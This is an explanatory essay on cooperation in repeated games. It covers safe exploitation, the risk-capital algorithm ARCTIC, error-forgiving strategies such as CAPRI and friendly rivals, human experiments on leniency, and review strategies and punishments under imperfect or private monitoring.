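The idea of risking one's winnings comes from work on zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. A player who sticks to the secure strategy can't lose on average, but she fails to profit from a weak opponent. *Safe Opponent Exploitation* (Ganzfried and Sandholm, 2015) studied when she can profit without giving up her guarantee. According to *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (2023), earlier work had conjectured that this was impossible, and Ganzfried and Sandholm showed that it is possible when the opponent has "gift" strategies available. A gift is a mistake that gives the secure player more than the value of the game. She can then risk up to that excess on a guess about how her opponent plays.

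The stake has to come from expected winnings, not lucky ones. Suppose Alice and Bob each show heads or tails, and Alice wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 if they don't. She can guarantee an average of zero by choosing at random. She does this in the first round and, if she wins, stakes the point by showing heads for certain in the second. If Bob anticipates this, he shows tails and she is back to 0. If she loses the first round, she chooses at random again and stays at −1 on average. Her overall average is −1/2, below the zero she could have guaranteed. Bob made no mistake in the first round, so he gave her no gift to stake. In the Prisoner's Dilemma the gift is easy to recognise, because when Alice defects and Bob cooperates, she is 4 points up without any luck.

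Later researchers have refined the method. For example, *Best of Both Worlds* (2025) proves that a player who combines the secure strategy with a learning rule can exploit weak opponents in repeated zero-sum games with essentially no expected risk. But while a zero-sum player who never receives a gift loses nothing by always playing safe, two players who wait for gifts in the Prisoner's Dilemma each lose 2 points a round.

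### Starting with a small budget

Roman and colleagues apply the same accounting to cooperation. They set a small total, epsilon, that Alice is prepared to lose over the match, and call it her "risk capital". She risks it by cooperating a little. If the other player reciprocates, she gains more than she risked and can use the gain to cooperate further.

Let *a*ₙ be the probability that she cooperates in round *n*. Roman and colleagues assume that her surplus in each round is *d* times the cooperation she offered in the round before, for some constant *d*. The most she can then afford is

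*a*ₙ = *a*ₙ₋₁ + *C* × *a*ₙ₋₂, where *C* = *d*/(P − S).

The probability with which Alice can cooperate grows geometrically, by a factor that approaches (1 + √(1 + 4*C*))/2 per round. When *C* is 1, the factor is the golden ratio, about 1.618. In that case, with an epsilon of 0.01 and P − S equal to 1, the probabilities in hundredths are the Fibonacci numbers 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, 21, 34, 55, 89. Alice can cooperate for certain from the twelfth round, and reducing epsilon to 0.0001 would only about double the wait. This is the basis for the claim that a small sacrifice of safety allows nearly full cooperation in a long match.

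Two assumptions need checking. The less serious one is in the recursion, which calculates each round's surplus as if Alice lost nothing by making her stake in that round. But her partner is still defecting in round one, so she loses the 0.01 she stakes and has nothing left for round two. Suppose the payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0, and her partner defects in round one, then cooperates in each later round with the probability Alice chose in the round before. If she always stakes all she has, her probabilities are 0.01, 0, 0.04, 0, 0.16, 0, 0.64, 0, and then 1 from the ninth round on. Her stake quadruples every two rounds because every point she risks brings back 4. Her probabilities rise less smoothly than the Fibonacci ones but just as quickly, so the claim still holds.

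The result depends much more on the other assumption, that the partner responds to the probability with which Alice intends to cooperate. Roman and colleagues state that they assume he can see this probability. An ordinary opponent sees only what she does, and a player who cooperates with probability 0.01 nearly always defects. Suppose the partner defects until he sees her cooperate once. Until then he behaves like a constant defector, against whom every cooperative move loses her 1 point. Her budget allows an expected loss of only 0.01, so the chance that she ever cooperates first is at most 0.01. In at least 99 matches out of 100 neither player ever cooperates, even if the match has no end. If both players have a budget of 0.01, either can start, and the chance that anyone does is at most 0.02.

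When players see only each other's moves, someone must risk losing the full P − S for cooperation to start reliably. Repetition never reduces this potential loss, but it spreads it over more rounds. A loss of 1 point in a 100-round match averages 0.01 per round, so a player who cares about her average loss per round can simply play tit-for-tat. Reducing the total loss from 1 point to 0.01 wouldn't be worthwhile anyway. Even with a partner who can see intentions, it would delay full cooperation by about ten rounds and forgo up to 2 points in each, while saving less than 1 point against a defector.

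Gradual growth does make sense when the amount of cooperation can vary. A merchant can send 1 per cent of a consignment, wait for payment, and then send 4 per cent. The growing stakes are actual shipments that the buyer can see, and the merchant needs only a small budget to begin.

### ARCTIC

Roman and colleagues built an algorithm on this idea and named it ARCTIC, for Accumulating Risk Capital Through Investing in Cooperation. The agent knows its security value and begins with risk capital of zero. In each round it does the following:

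1. It assumes that it faces an adversary, with a probability of one minus its capital, and otherwise a reciprocator. The adversary does whatever is worst for the agent. The reciprocator cooperates more in future if the agent now cooperates with at least some probability *x*, and less if it doesn't.
2. It chooses the strategy with the highest expected payoff on that assumption, counting future rounds.
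3. After the round it adds to its capital the difference between its expected payoff and the security value, up to a maximum of 1.

An agent with no capital expects an adversary and defects. If the other player does something generous, the agent's capital rises and cooperation starts to look worthwhile. If the other player then defects, the capital falls and the agent becomes wary again. This resembles tit-for-tat with a longer memory. After a long run of good behaviour by the other player, the agent may tolerate one defection.

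Their Prisoner's Dilemma has T = 1, R = 3/4, P = 1/4 and S = 0, and they discount the future by a factor of 0.9 each round. An agent that cooperates half the time loses 0.125 against an adversary, but against a true reciprocator who then always cooperates, the later gains are worth 6.75. The agent should therefore cooperate half the time once its capital passes about 0.02. At that point it risks several times what the rule for exact security would permit. However, one betrayal makes its capital negative, and it then defects until someone restores its capital. Its total loss stays below 0.25, which is the loss from one unreciprocated cooperation and also the most that grim trigger can lose.

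Roman and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train neural networks to play the Prisoner's Dilemma and their Stag Hunt this way, with *x* set at one half. The networks played matches of 100 rounds, and the security value in both games is 25 points a match. The researchers also tried starting the agent with a capital of 1.

| ARCTIC's score over 100 rounds | Against a defector | With its copy | If both always cooperated |
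|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma, no starting capital | 24.82 | 34.12 | 75 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, starting capital of 1 | 24.64 | 45.35 | 75 |
| Stag Hunt, no starting capital | 24.85 | 27.02 | 100 |
| Stag Hunt, starting capital of 1 | 24.60 | 73.36 | 100 |

ARCTIC's protection against exploitation works. It lost less than a fifth of a point against the defector in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where an agent that Roman and colleagues trained simply to believe in reciprocators scored 9.89. Cooperation is more modest. With these payoffs, a score of 34.12 means that a pair cooperated on 18 per cent of moves, and 45.35 means 41 per cent. The gap to 75, the score for full cooperation, is partly due to the design. An agent that thinks cooperating half the time will satisfy its partner has no reason to do more, and two players who cooperate half the time score 50.

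But two agents that start with no capital and risk only what they have won should never cooperate, and each should score 25. The first surplus seems to have come from accidental cooperation. Had ARCTIC always defected in its match against the defector, both players would have scored 25. Instead, ARCTIC scored 24.82 and the defector 25.56. Each cooperative move lowers ARCTIC's score by 0.25 and raises the defector's by 0.75, so both scores imply that ARCTIC cooperated about 0.7 times per match. Roman and colleagues trained the networks with a term that rewards some randomness in their choices, which probably caused these moves. In separate simulations, where they computed the best response directly, they made 5 per cent of actions random. An accidental cooperative move gives the other agent capital to risk. If both agents sometimes cooperate by accident, both gain, since each such move gives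 the other player three times what the cooperating player loses.

The score of 34.12 therefore depended on the agents being slightly exploitable, so it isn't evidence that exactly secure agents cooperate. The Stag Hunt score supports this. Without starting capital, two ARCTIC agents barely beat mutual defection, in a game where ordinary learning agents had cooperated with their copies almost every time. Deliberately giving agents starting capital worked far better than relying on accidental exploitability. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent with a starting capital of 1 scored 0.18 points less against the defector than an agent starting from zero, but 11.23 points more with its copy. A designer would have to expect about sixty defectors for every copy before preferring to start from zero.

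ARCTIC protects its user only from security loss. Roman and colleagues concede that another agent could push ARCTIC into accepting less than a fair share, as long as it still receives more than its security value. ARCTIC would record a healthy surplus and go on cooperating.

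## Can a strategy forgive mistakes without inviting abuse?

A player using tit-for-tat receives at most one sucker's payoff that goes unanswered, and two players who use it always cooperate. But this assumes that nobody makes mistakes, and in practice people press the wrong button and deliveries go missing. Suppose each intended move turns into the opposite one with a small probability *e*, and both players see the actual move. (Errors that only one player sees are harder to deal with.) Neither player sees what the other intended, so when Bob defects by accident, Alice can't tell whether it was deliberate.

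### One slip between two tit-for-tat players

Alice and Bob both play tit-for-tat and have been cooperating when Bob defects by accident. In the next round Alice copies his defection, while he copies her earlier cooperation. In the round after that he defects and she cooperates. They go on taking turns at exploiting each other, which gives each an average of 2.5, until somebody slips again. That second slip is equally likely to bring back mutual cooperation or to start a run of mutual defection, and a run of mutual defection lasts until another slip returns them to taking turns. Over a long match they spend a quarter of the rounds cooperating, half taking turns and a quarter defecting, so each averages

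¼ × 3 + ½ × 2.5 + ¼ × 1 = 2.25.

The error rate doesn't affect this result, because if slips become ten times rarer, each phase lasts ten times longer and still takes up the same share of the match. Two players who tossed a coin every round would also average 2.25. Molander (1985), in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, shows that tit-for-tat's performance falls drastically even at arbitrarily low levels of noise. This holds only for long matches. If one move in a thousand goes wrong, only about one ten-round match in fifty contains a slip.

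Van Lange, Ouwerkerk and Tazelaar, in *How to Overcome the Detrimental Effects of Noise in Social Interaction*, found that accidental errors also lowered cooperation among people whose partner strictly followed tit-for-tat.

Tit-for-tat is still secure when players make mistakes. A constant defector can exploit Alice only in the first round and when she cooperates by accident. But she has lost cooperation with her copy, and the obvious way to restore it is to forgive.

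### Forgiving at random

A player using generous tit-for-tat cooperates after the other player cooperates, and cooperates with some probability *q* after the other defects. If *q* is 1/3, an accidental defection leads to two rounds of retaliation on average before two such players return to mutual cooperation, and their average payoff per round approaches 3 as these accidents become rare.

The weakness is that a constant defector gets the same forgiveness. Alice cooperates with him in one round out of three, so she averages 0.67 and he averages 2.33. Her security loss is *q*(P − S), the same formula as in a single encounter with *q* in place of *p*. Tit-for-tat loses only once, so its average loss per round shrinks as the match gets longer, but Alice's loss recurs in every round.

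She can choose a smaller *q*. The table assumes that one move in a thousand is a mistake when she plays her copy, and it ignores mistakes against the defector.

| Probability of forgiving | Average with a copy | Average against a constant defector |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.25 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 2.91 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 2.99 | 0.9 |
| 1/3 | 3.00 | 0.67 |

This is much better than in a single encounter, where a guarantee of 0.9 allowed an average of only 1.29 with a copy. Forgiving one defection in a hundred is nearly enough here because slips are so rare. If one move in a hundred went wrong, the same player would average only 2.55 with her copy, since new slips would often occur before she had forgiven the old ones. The generosity she needs, and therefore her security loss, depends on how often players make mistakes.

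Bob's incentives set the upper limit on *q*. Murase and Baek give it as the smaller of 1 − (T − R)/(R − S) and (R − P)/(T − P), which here are 1/3 and 1/2. The two terms come from the two opponents that are enough to test whether a strategy is a partner. An opponent who defects after each round of mutual cooperation earns as much as a cooperator when *q* is 1/3, and one who always defects does so when *q* is 1/2. Alice therefore has to keep *q* below 1/3 if she wants Bob to lose by cheating.

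### Other ways to forgive

Under tit-for-two-tats, Alice defects only if Bob defected in both of the last two rounds. A single slip therefore triggers no retaliation, and a constant defector can exploit her for only two rounds. But if Bob alternates between defecting and cooperating, he never defects twice in a row, so Alice always cooperates. He averages 4 while she averages 1.5. Alice has no security loss, but Bob outscores her and earns more than he would by always cooperating.

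Win-stay lose-shift cooperates if both players made the same move in the last round and defects if their moves differed. If Alice and Bob both use it and Bob defects by mistake, their moves differ, so both defect in the next round. Their moves then match, so both return to cooperating. Neither player needs to remember more than the last round. Against a constant defector, however, Alice cooperates again after each mutual defection. She alternates between getting 0 and 1, for an average of 0.5, while the defector alternates between 5 and 1, for an average of 3.

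| | With a copy, rare slips | User against a constant defector | The constant defector | The most any opponent can average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 2.25 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Generous tit-for-tat, *q* = 1/3 | 3 | 0.67 | 2.33 | 3 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 3 | 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| Tit-for-two-tats | 3 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

The last column answers a different question from the third. A 3 in the last column means that exploiting the strategy doesn't pay, because an opponent could have had 3 by cooperating. It doesn't mean that the strategy's user is safe. The defector who faces win-stay lose-shift is no better off than a cooperator would be, and his opponent gets half of what she could have guaranteed. (Here he is no worse off either, because T + P happens to equal 2R. If he discounts the future at all, defecting pays.)

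Molander writes that a player can add some generosity to tit-for-tat without running the risk of exploitation. This is true in the sense that the other player can't profit compared with cooperating, but the generous player can still suffer a security loss. Removing the profit from exploitation may be all Alice needs against an opponent who responds to incentives, but it doesn't protect her from one who is spiteful, broken or stupid.

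### Making the offender pay

Unlike the strategies above, contrite tit-for-tat requires the offender to make amends before being forgiven. Both players begin in good standing. A player falls into bad standing by defecting against somebody in good standing, and regains good standing by cooperating. A contrite player defects only when she is in good standing and the other player is in bad standing.

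Suppose Bob defects by mistake. His standing becomes bad, so in the next round Alice defects, and he cooperates because he knows he is in the wrong. That restores his standing, and Alice keeps hers because her defection was justified. Both then cooperate. Over the two rounds each scores one 5 and one 0, which is 1 point less than if Bob had not made the mistake.

If Bob defects on purpose, the same thing happens. He scores 5 and then has to accept 0 before Alice will cooperate again, so he averages 2.5 instead of 3. If he never makes amends, she defects against him for the rest of the match and he gains from only one round. Alice doesn't need to work out what he intended, since the penalty is the same either way and an honest partner will accept it.

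So when both players see the errors, the conflict largely disappears in a long match. But the players have to keep track of who is in the wrong, and they have to agree about it. If Alice thinks Bob's standing is bad and he thinks it is good, he'll mistake her justified defection for an attack.

### Friendly rivals

Murase and Baek searched for a rule that could do the same job by looking only at the last few moves. They required that two copies of the strategy spend nearly all their time cooperating as errors become rare. They also required that, without errors, no opponent end up with a higher long-run average payoff than the strategy's user, whatever has happened before. A strategy that meets both requirements is called a friendly rival.

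Any such strategy is also a partner. If Alice uses it, Bob's average is at most hers, and the two averages add up to at most 2R. Bob therefore can't average more than R, so he can't gain by departing from cooperation.

With a memory of one round there are 16 deterministic strategies, leaving aside the opening move, because a strategy has to choose one of two moves after each of four outcomes. None of them qualifies, and the reasons are short:

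- After mutual cooperation, the strategy must cooperate, or two copies couldn't keep cooperating.
- After being exploited, it must defect, or Bob could defect forever while Alice cooperates.
- After mutual defection, it must defect, or a constant defector would exploit Alice every other round, as he does with win-stay lose-shift.

The only choice left is what to do after exploiting the other player. If the strategy cooperates, it is tit-for-tat, which gets stuck in long runs of retaliation. If it defects, it is grim trigger, which never recovers from a mistake.

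There are 65,536 deterministic strategies with a memory of two rounds, and 8 of them are friendly rivals. With a memory of three rounds there are about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ strategies, too many to test one by one, so Murase and Baek used a supercomputer to run algorithms that tested whole sets of strategies at once. They found 7,018,265,885,034 friendly rivals, about one strategy in 2.6 million.

TFT-ATFT, one of the eight with a two-round memory, usually plays tit-for-tat but does the opposite after its user has defected by mistake. Suppose Bob uses it and defects by mistake while Alice, who copies his last move each round, cooperates. In the next round he defects again because she cooperated, and she defects too. He then cooperates because she defected, while she copies his second defection. After these two rounds both cooperate again, and their totals are equal.

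### CAPRI

Murase and Baek single out one three-round strategy because they can state it in plain language. Its name, CAPRI, comes from its five rules:

1. Cooperate if both players cooperated in all of the last three rounds.
2. Accept punishment: if you defected by mistake, go on cooperating while the other player punishes you.
3. Punish: if the other player breaks off mutual cooperation, defect once and then cooperate.
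4. Recover: if either player cooperates during a run of mutual defection, cooperate.
5. Otherwise, defect.

After Bob slips, two CAPRI players get back to cooperation as quickly as contrite players do:

| Round | Alice | Bob | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cooperates | defects | Bob slips |
| 2 | defects | cooperates | Alice punishes and Bob accepts |
| 3 | cooperates | cooperates | both rules call for cooperation again |

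No friendly rival can do it faster, because Alice has to defect at least once to stay level. If Bob defects again in round 2, none of the first four rules applies, so Alice defects under the fifth and keeps defecting.

The fourth rule matters because two slips close together can end in mutual defection. One accidental cooperation is then enough to bring both players back, but it takes more than one accidental defection to end cooperation. When errors are rare, pairs of errors are much rarer, so the players spend almost all their time cooperating. Bob can't profit from this rule, because to trigger it he has to cooperate while Alice defects, and he loses as much by doing so as he could then take from her.

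The same rules fail if Alice remembers only two rounds. Suppose Bob alternates between cooperating and defecting. He defects, and Alice punishes him while he cooperates. She goes back to cooperating, and he defects again. Looking back two rounds, she sees that she defected and then cooperated, while he cooperated and then defected. She would see the same thing if she had defected by mistake and he had punished her, so she accepts his defection as punishment and cooperates. Over each four rounds Bob gets 3, 5, 0 and 5, an average of 3.25, and Alice gets 3, 0, 5 and 0, an average of 2. If she remembered three rounds, she would see that Bob defected before she did, and she would defect.

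### When staying level is not enough

Friendly rivals protect their users from being outscored. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, this also rules out a long-run security loss, as it does for any rival. The same is true whenever S + T is at least 2P, because every round then gives the two players at least 2P in total, so a player who isn't outscored averages at least P in the long run.

If S + T is smaller, the protection fails. Suppose the payoffs are 5, 4.5, 4 and 0, with which tit-for-tat also failed, and Alice uses CAPRI while Bob defects in every third round. Each time, she punishes him once, he accepts it, and they cooperate once before he defects again. Over each three rounds, both get 0, 5 and 4.5 in some order, an average of 3.17. Alice scores as much as Bob, but she could have guaranteed herself at least 4 per round by always defecting.

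Murase and Baek point out that whether a strategy is a friendly rival doesn't depend on the exact payoffs, as long as mutual cooperation is the best joint result and exploiting yields a higher payoff than being exploited. The same list of friendly rivals therefore applies to the Stag Hunt and Chicken. A player can also announce the strategy in advance, since knowing it doesn't help an opponent get ahead.

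### The small print

The guarantees hold in the limit as errors become rare. At one slip per hundred moves, Alice's accidental cooperation against a constant defector lowers her payoff by about 0.02 a round, because under the fourth rule she follows each slip with a second cooperative move. When slips are common, players often make a second one before recovering from the first, and CAPRI responds to many such pairs by defecting.

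They also hold only without discounting, because partners and rivals still need different first moves in a match that may end. According to *Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions* (2025), longer memory supports cooperation in endless games, but short matches provide too little history for it to help.

A friendly rival needs a longer memory in a larger group. In the public-goods game, each of *n* players can put a token into a pool, which grows before everybody shares it equally. With three players, Charlie may see Alice defect against Bob without being able to tell whether she is punishing a slip or starting an attack. A friendly rival must therefore remember at least *n* rounds. In *Friendly-rivalry solution to the iterated n-person public-goods game*, Murase and Baek (2021) constructed one that works for any number of players and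 remembers 2*n* − 1 rounds. Each player counts defections since the last round of full cooperation, and anyone with fewer defections than another player defects until the counts are equal. With three players, the strategy remembers five rounds and corrects any one or two slips.

Recovering from full defection takes very long in larger groups, because all but one of the players must cooperate by accident in the same round. With ten players and a 1% chance of error per move, that happens about once in 10¹⁷ rounds.

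### What people do

*Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, 2012) examined whether people solve the problem in any of these ways. In the experiment, 384 people at Harvard played repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas for money. After each round a match had a 7/8 chance of continuing, so matches lasted eight rounds on average, and players then changed partners. In the main treatments, each intended move had a one-in-eight chance of being reversed. Players were told when their own move had been reversed, but saw only the other player's actual move, not the intended one.

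Cooperating cost 2 units and gave the other player 3, 4, 5 or 8 units, depending on the treatment. With a benefit of 3 units, always defecting is the only equilibrium, and people cooperated in 32 per cent of rounds. With benefits of 4, 5 and 8 units, they cooperated in 49, 61 and 59 per cent.

People were slow to retaliate. In the three treatments where cooperation can be an equilibrium, they cooperated in 63 to 67 per cent of the rounds that followed a partner's first defection. At the highest benefit, Fudenberg and colleagues also varied the error rate:

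| Error rate | Cooperation after a partner's first defection | Return to cooperation after punishing | Cooperation overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 19% | 78% |
| 1 in 16 | 77% | 47% | 82% |
| 1 in 8 | 66% | 32% | 59% |

Many players said afterwards that they had assumed the first defection was an error. They seem to have been thinking strategically, not just being kind. At the end of each session they divided some money between themselves and a stranger, and those who gave more were no more likely to overlook a defection.

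Fudenberg and colleagues then estimated which of 20 strategies best explained each person's moves in the last four matches. When the benefit was highest and one move in eight was an error, 20 per cent played tit-for-two-tats, 7 per cent played tit-for-tat and 23 per cent always defected. They found nobody using win-stay lose-shift in the main treatments, although they had chosen the highest benefit so that this strategy would be an equilibrium. They guessed that cooperating after mutual defection would seem odd to most people.

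Against the strategies others used at that benefit, the lenient tit-for-two-tats would have earned an average of 29.7 units a match, compared with 21.0 for always defecting. Defecting once at the start and then playing tit-for-two-tats would have earned 0.2 per cent more, but nobody did it. So tit-for-two-tats did well, although an opponent could abuse it, because hardly anybody tried to. With only about eleven matches each, players may not have had time to learn how. FORRT's catalogue of replication attempts lists one replication of *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, from 2016, and classes it as successful.

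### Friendly rivals among strangers

CAPRI probably wouldn't sustain mutual cooperation with people like these. Suppose Alice uses CAPRI, Bob plays tit-for-two-tats, and Alice slips, defecting by mistake. She is ready to accept punishment, but Bob overlooks a single defection and cooperates. None of CAPRI's first four rules covers an unpunished defection, so Alice starts defecting. Two rounds later Bob defects too, and both keep defecting until one of them slips again. The result is worse with somebody who always cooperates, because after her first slip Alice exploits him for as long as neither of them slips again.

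Murase and Baek count this last property as an advantage. If friendly rivals treated unconditional cooperators as equals, those cooperators could multiply in a population and then attract defectors. About 4.3 trillion of the 7 trillion friendly rivals with a three-round memory take advantage of unconditional cooperators. But the property makes "friendly" a rather narrow description, because CAPRI cooperates reliably with opponents who punish defections as promptly as it does, and many well-meaning people don't punish that promptly.

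Even two friendly rivals can fail to recover from a mistake. Suppose Alice uses CAPRI and Bob uses TFT-ATFT. If Bob defects by mistake, he defects again, expecting Alice to defect too before he returns to cooperating. She treats his second defection as an attack, and by the time he cooperates, she no longer cooperates in return. Both then keep defecting until one of them cooperates by mistake.

Simulated evolution gives mixed results. In their first paper on CAPRI, Murase and Baek had it compete with strategies that react only to the last move, and it came to dominate under almost all conditions. But they had set the simulation up so that one in every hundred newcomers used CAPRI. In *Grouping promotes both partnership and rivalry with long memory in direct reciprocity*, Murase and Baek (2023) drew the newcomers from all strategies with up to three rounds of memory. In a single well-mixed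 population, friendly rivals then made up only about one player in a thousand, because being either a partner or a rival was usually good enough. They took over when the population was split into small groups whose members played among themselves and occasionally copied outsiders. Inside a small group it helps not to be outscored, while between groups the more cooperative one earns more and others copy it, so a strategy needs to be both a partner and a rival.

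Long memory also has a disadvantage. *Direct reciprocity between individuals that use different strategy spaces* reports simulations in which players with shorter memories frequently outperformed those with longer ones, even though longer memories tended to raise payoffs for the whole population.

Some recent work looks for strategies that can correct errors even when the two players' strategies are not identical. *Evolutionary dynamics under coordinated reciprocity* (2025) describes one called CORE, which uses a threshold that can differ between players. Two CORE players with the same threshold correct errors and return to cooperation, while those with different thresholds still cooperate, but somewhat less. By contrast, "all-or-none" strategies, which extend win-stay lose-shift to longer memories, end in mutual defection when the two players' memories differ in length.

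## What happens when the players cannot see the same events?

The remedies for mistakes described so far work only if both players see the same moves, including the mistaken ones. Suppose a supplier sends a delivery that disappears on the road. He knows only that he sent it, and his customer knows only that nothing arrived. He doesn't know he should make amends, and when she withholds payment, he can't tell whether she is punishing him, has made a mistake, or is cheating.

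Economists sort these cases by what the players observe. Under perfect monitoring, everyone sees the actual moves. Under public monitoring, everyone sees the same signal, which may be misleading. Under private monitoring, each player gets a separate signal and never sees the other's. Private monitoring also requires that players cannot infer each other's moves from their payoffs, as they could if they were able to tell a 3 from a 0. The payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 are therefore averages here, and the payoff in any one round also depends on luck.

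Contrite tit-for-tat breaks down when one player misreads a move and the other doesn't know it. Suppose Bob cooperates and Alice misreads this as a defection. In the next round she defects, believing this is justified, while he cooperates, which she takes as restoring his good standing. But Bob saw her defection as unprovoked, so he defects in the following round, when she has returned to cooperating. They keep alternating defections, as two tit-for-tat players do after a single mistake, until one of them misreads another move.

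Plain tit-for-tat also becomes less secure. If Alice misreads one move in twenty, she cooperates with a constant defector in one round out of twenty and loses 0.05 a round on average, however long the match lasts.

### Counting over many rounds

Alice can't rely on a single reading, but she can count the defections she records. Suppose she misreads 5 per cent of Bob's moves at random. If he always cooperates, her record of 100 rounds will show about 5 defections, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.05 × 0.95), or about 2.2. If she raises the alarm only when the count is more than two standard deviations above 5, which means 10 or more, Bob can hide about 4 real defections among the false ones.

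The standard deviation grows with the square root of the number of rounds reviewed, so the amount a player can cheat without being detected grows more slowly than the number of rounds.

| Rounds in the review | Expected misreadings | Room for extra defections | Room per 100 rounds | Rounds before a constant defector sets off the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 4.4 | 4.4 | 11 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 13.8 | 1.4 | 67 |
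| 10,000 | 500 | 43.6 | 0.44 | 573 |

Bob can't safely use all of this room, because if he does, his expected count is right at the limit and he fails about half of his reviews.

The last column shows the drawback of a long review, assuming that Alice stops cooperating as soon as the count passes the limit for the whole review. If she waits for the review to end, a constant defector exploits her for all 10,000 rounds. She could add a rule to stop after five recorded defections in a row, which misreadings alone would cause in only about one in 300 reviews of 10,000 rounds. This rule would catch a constant defector in about six rounds, but Bob could usually avoid triggering it by cooperating every fifth round.

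### Review strategies

Radner (1985), in *Repeated Principal-Agent Games with Discounting*, built an equilibrium out of repeated reviews. An agent works for a principal, who sees whether each job succeeds but not how hard the agent tried. The principal pays a constant wage for *R* periods and then counts the successes. If the count falls short of the average under full effort by no more than a margin *B*, a new review begins. Otherwise both return to the equilibrium of the single-period game for a penalty phase before starting a new review.

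The margin in Radner's construction grows in proportion to *R* raised to some power between 1/2 and 1. Since the power is above 1/2, the margin outgrows random variation and an honest agent hardly ever fails a long review, and since it is below 1, the margin shrinks as a share of the review. If Alice's margin of 4.4 in 100 rounds grew with the power 3/4, it would be 138 in 10,000 rounds, which is more than six standard deviations. An honest Bob would almost never fail that review, whereas with a margin of two standard deviations he fails about one review in forty, however long it is. But a cheat could hide about 1.4 defections per 100 rounds over the 10,000 rounds, compared with 0.44 under the two-standard-deviation margin.

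Radner proves that sufficiently patient players can get as close as they like to the efficient outcome in this way. His earlier paper, *Monitoring Cooperative Agreements in a Repeated Principal-Agent Relationship* (1981), covered relationships of fixed length and reached only an epsilon equilibrium, in which neither player can gain more than a small amount by departing from the plan.

The reviews also distort effort. An agent who meets the quota early can slack off until the next review, and one who has fallen too far behind has little reason to keep trying. Radner suggests giving the agent a share of any successes beyond the quota, and making the penalty longer the further the agent falls short.

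An agent who never works can exploit a principal who uses these strategies. The principal could guarantee herself a payoff of zero by paying nothing, but she pays throughout the review phase, imposes the penalty and then starts paying again. If the penalty phase is as long as the review phase, the agent exploits her in half of all periods, and longer reviews do not reduce that share.

### Punishing bad luck

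In *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, Green and Porter (1984) studied a cartel whose members can't see how much the others produce. They all see the market price, which falls if somebody overproduces but also if demand is weak. When the price drops too far, the firms stop restricting output for a while. In equilibrium nobody cheats, so weak demand causes all of these price wars. The firms have to fight them anyway, since otherwise cheating would be profitable.

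A version for the Prisoner's Dilemma shows how much this costs. Suppose both players hear an alarm, which sounds with probability *e* in a round when both cooperate and with a higher probability *b* when one defects. It doesn't reveal who defected. After an alarm, the players use a random device that both can see to decide whether to defect forever, with the lowest probability that deters cheating. A cheat gains 2 at once, so the extra alarms he causes must cost him 2. Honest players face the same punishment with probability *e*, which costs them *e*/(*b* − *e*) times as much. If they are patient enough for the threat to work, each therefore averages

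3 − 2*e*/(*b* − *e*).

If *e* is 5 per cent and *b* is 95 per cent, this comes to 2.89. With *e* unchanged, it falls to 2 when *b* is 15 per cent and to 1, the same as mutual defection, when *b* is 10 per cent. Greater patience allows milder punishments but doesn't raise this value, because the discount factor doesn't appear in the formula.

The loss arises because the punishment hurts both players. If the signal gave some indication of who had defected, the players could transfer future payoffs from the suspect to the other player and lose much less in total. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Eric Maskin used this idea in 1994 to prove a folk theorem for public monitoring, which requires signals that allow the players to identify deviations statistically. In Sugaya and Wolitzky's formulation of such conditions (*Non-Recursive Dynamic Incentives*, 2025), transfers that depend on the signal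 must be able to give one player a reason to keep to the agreed move without disturbing the other player's incentives. Fudenberg and Yamamoto (2010), in *Repeated Games Where the Payoffs and Monitoring Structure Are Unknown*, found similar conditions for players who are unsure how signals relate to moves.

Like the folk theorem for perfect monitoring, these results concern equilibria, so they don't limit what Alice loses if Bob departs from the plan anyway.

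### When each player has a different record

Under private monitoring, the players see no shared event that marks the start of a punishment, so Alice has to guess what Bob has seen. *Repeated Games with Correlated Private Monitoring and Secret Price Cuts* (Matsushima, 2002) explains how this guessing can undermine a review strategy. Two firms agree to keep prices high, and each sees only its own sales. In a recession both sell little, so a firm with poor sales infers that its rival probably has poor sales too and will suspect a secret price cut. The firm then expects to fail its review and has little reason to keep cooperating.

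In Matsushima's solution, each firm instead counts how often its own signals show a pattern that a price cut by the rival makes more likely but a recession does not. The rival then cannot tell from its own sales how the other firm's review of it is going. Such a pattern almost always exists if each firm can receive enough different signals relative to the number of possible demand states and rival moves. The signals need not be accurate, but the firms must be patient. Matsushima concludes that a full cartel can hold even if the firms never communicate, contrary to the economist George Stigler's 1964 argument that secret price cuts would undermine cartels.

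In 2002, Jeffrey Ely and Juuso Välimäki proved a folk theorem for the Prisoner's Dilemma in which players don't need to guess what the other has observed. The theorem assumes that players are patient and signals are almost perfect. It uses belief-free equilibria, which Heller (2017), in *Instability of Belief-free Equilibria*, defines as equilibria in which each player's plan remains a best reply whatever the other player has observed.

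In one such strategy, Alice always cooperates after mutual cooperation and after exploiting Bob. She cooperates one time in three after he exploits her, and two times in three after mutual defection. If she reads his moves correctly, Bob averages 3 over a long match whatever he does, so he has no reason to guess what she has seen. If each player independently misreads 5 per cent of moves, slightly different probabilities still make Bob's average the same whatever he does. Two players who use them average 2.89 each, compared with 2.25 for two tit-for-tat players.

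But because Bob always gets 3, he gets 3 even if he always defects. Alice then cooperates in half the rounds and averages 0.5, half what she could have guaranteed herself.

For the same reason, such an equilibrium is fragile in a population. Against Alice's strategy, constant defectors and constant cooperators both get 3. Against a defector, another defector gets 1 and a player using Alice's strategy gets 0.5, so a small group of defectors would spread. Heller proves that any belief-free equilibrium of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, other than constant defection, can unravel through a sequence of such invasions, and he sketches how to extend this to some review strategies. Contrary to what these equilibria predict, people in an experiment he cites retaliated more severely when their information was more accurate.

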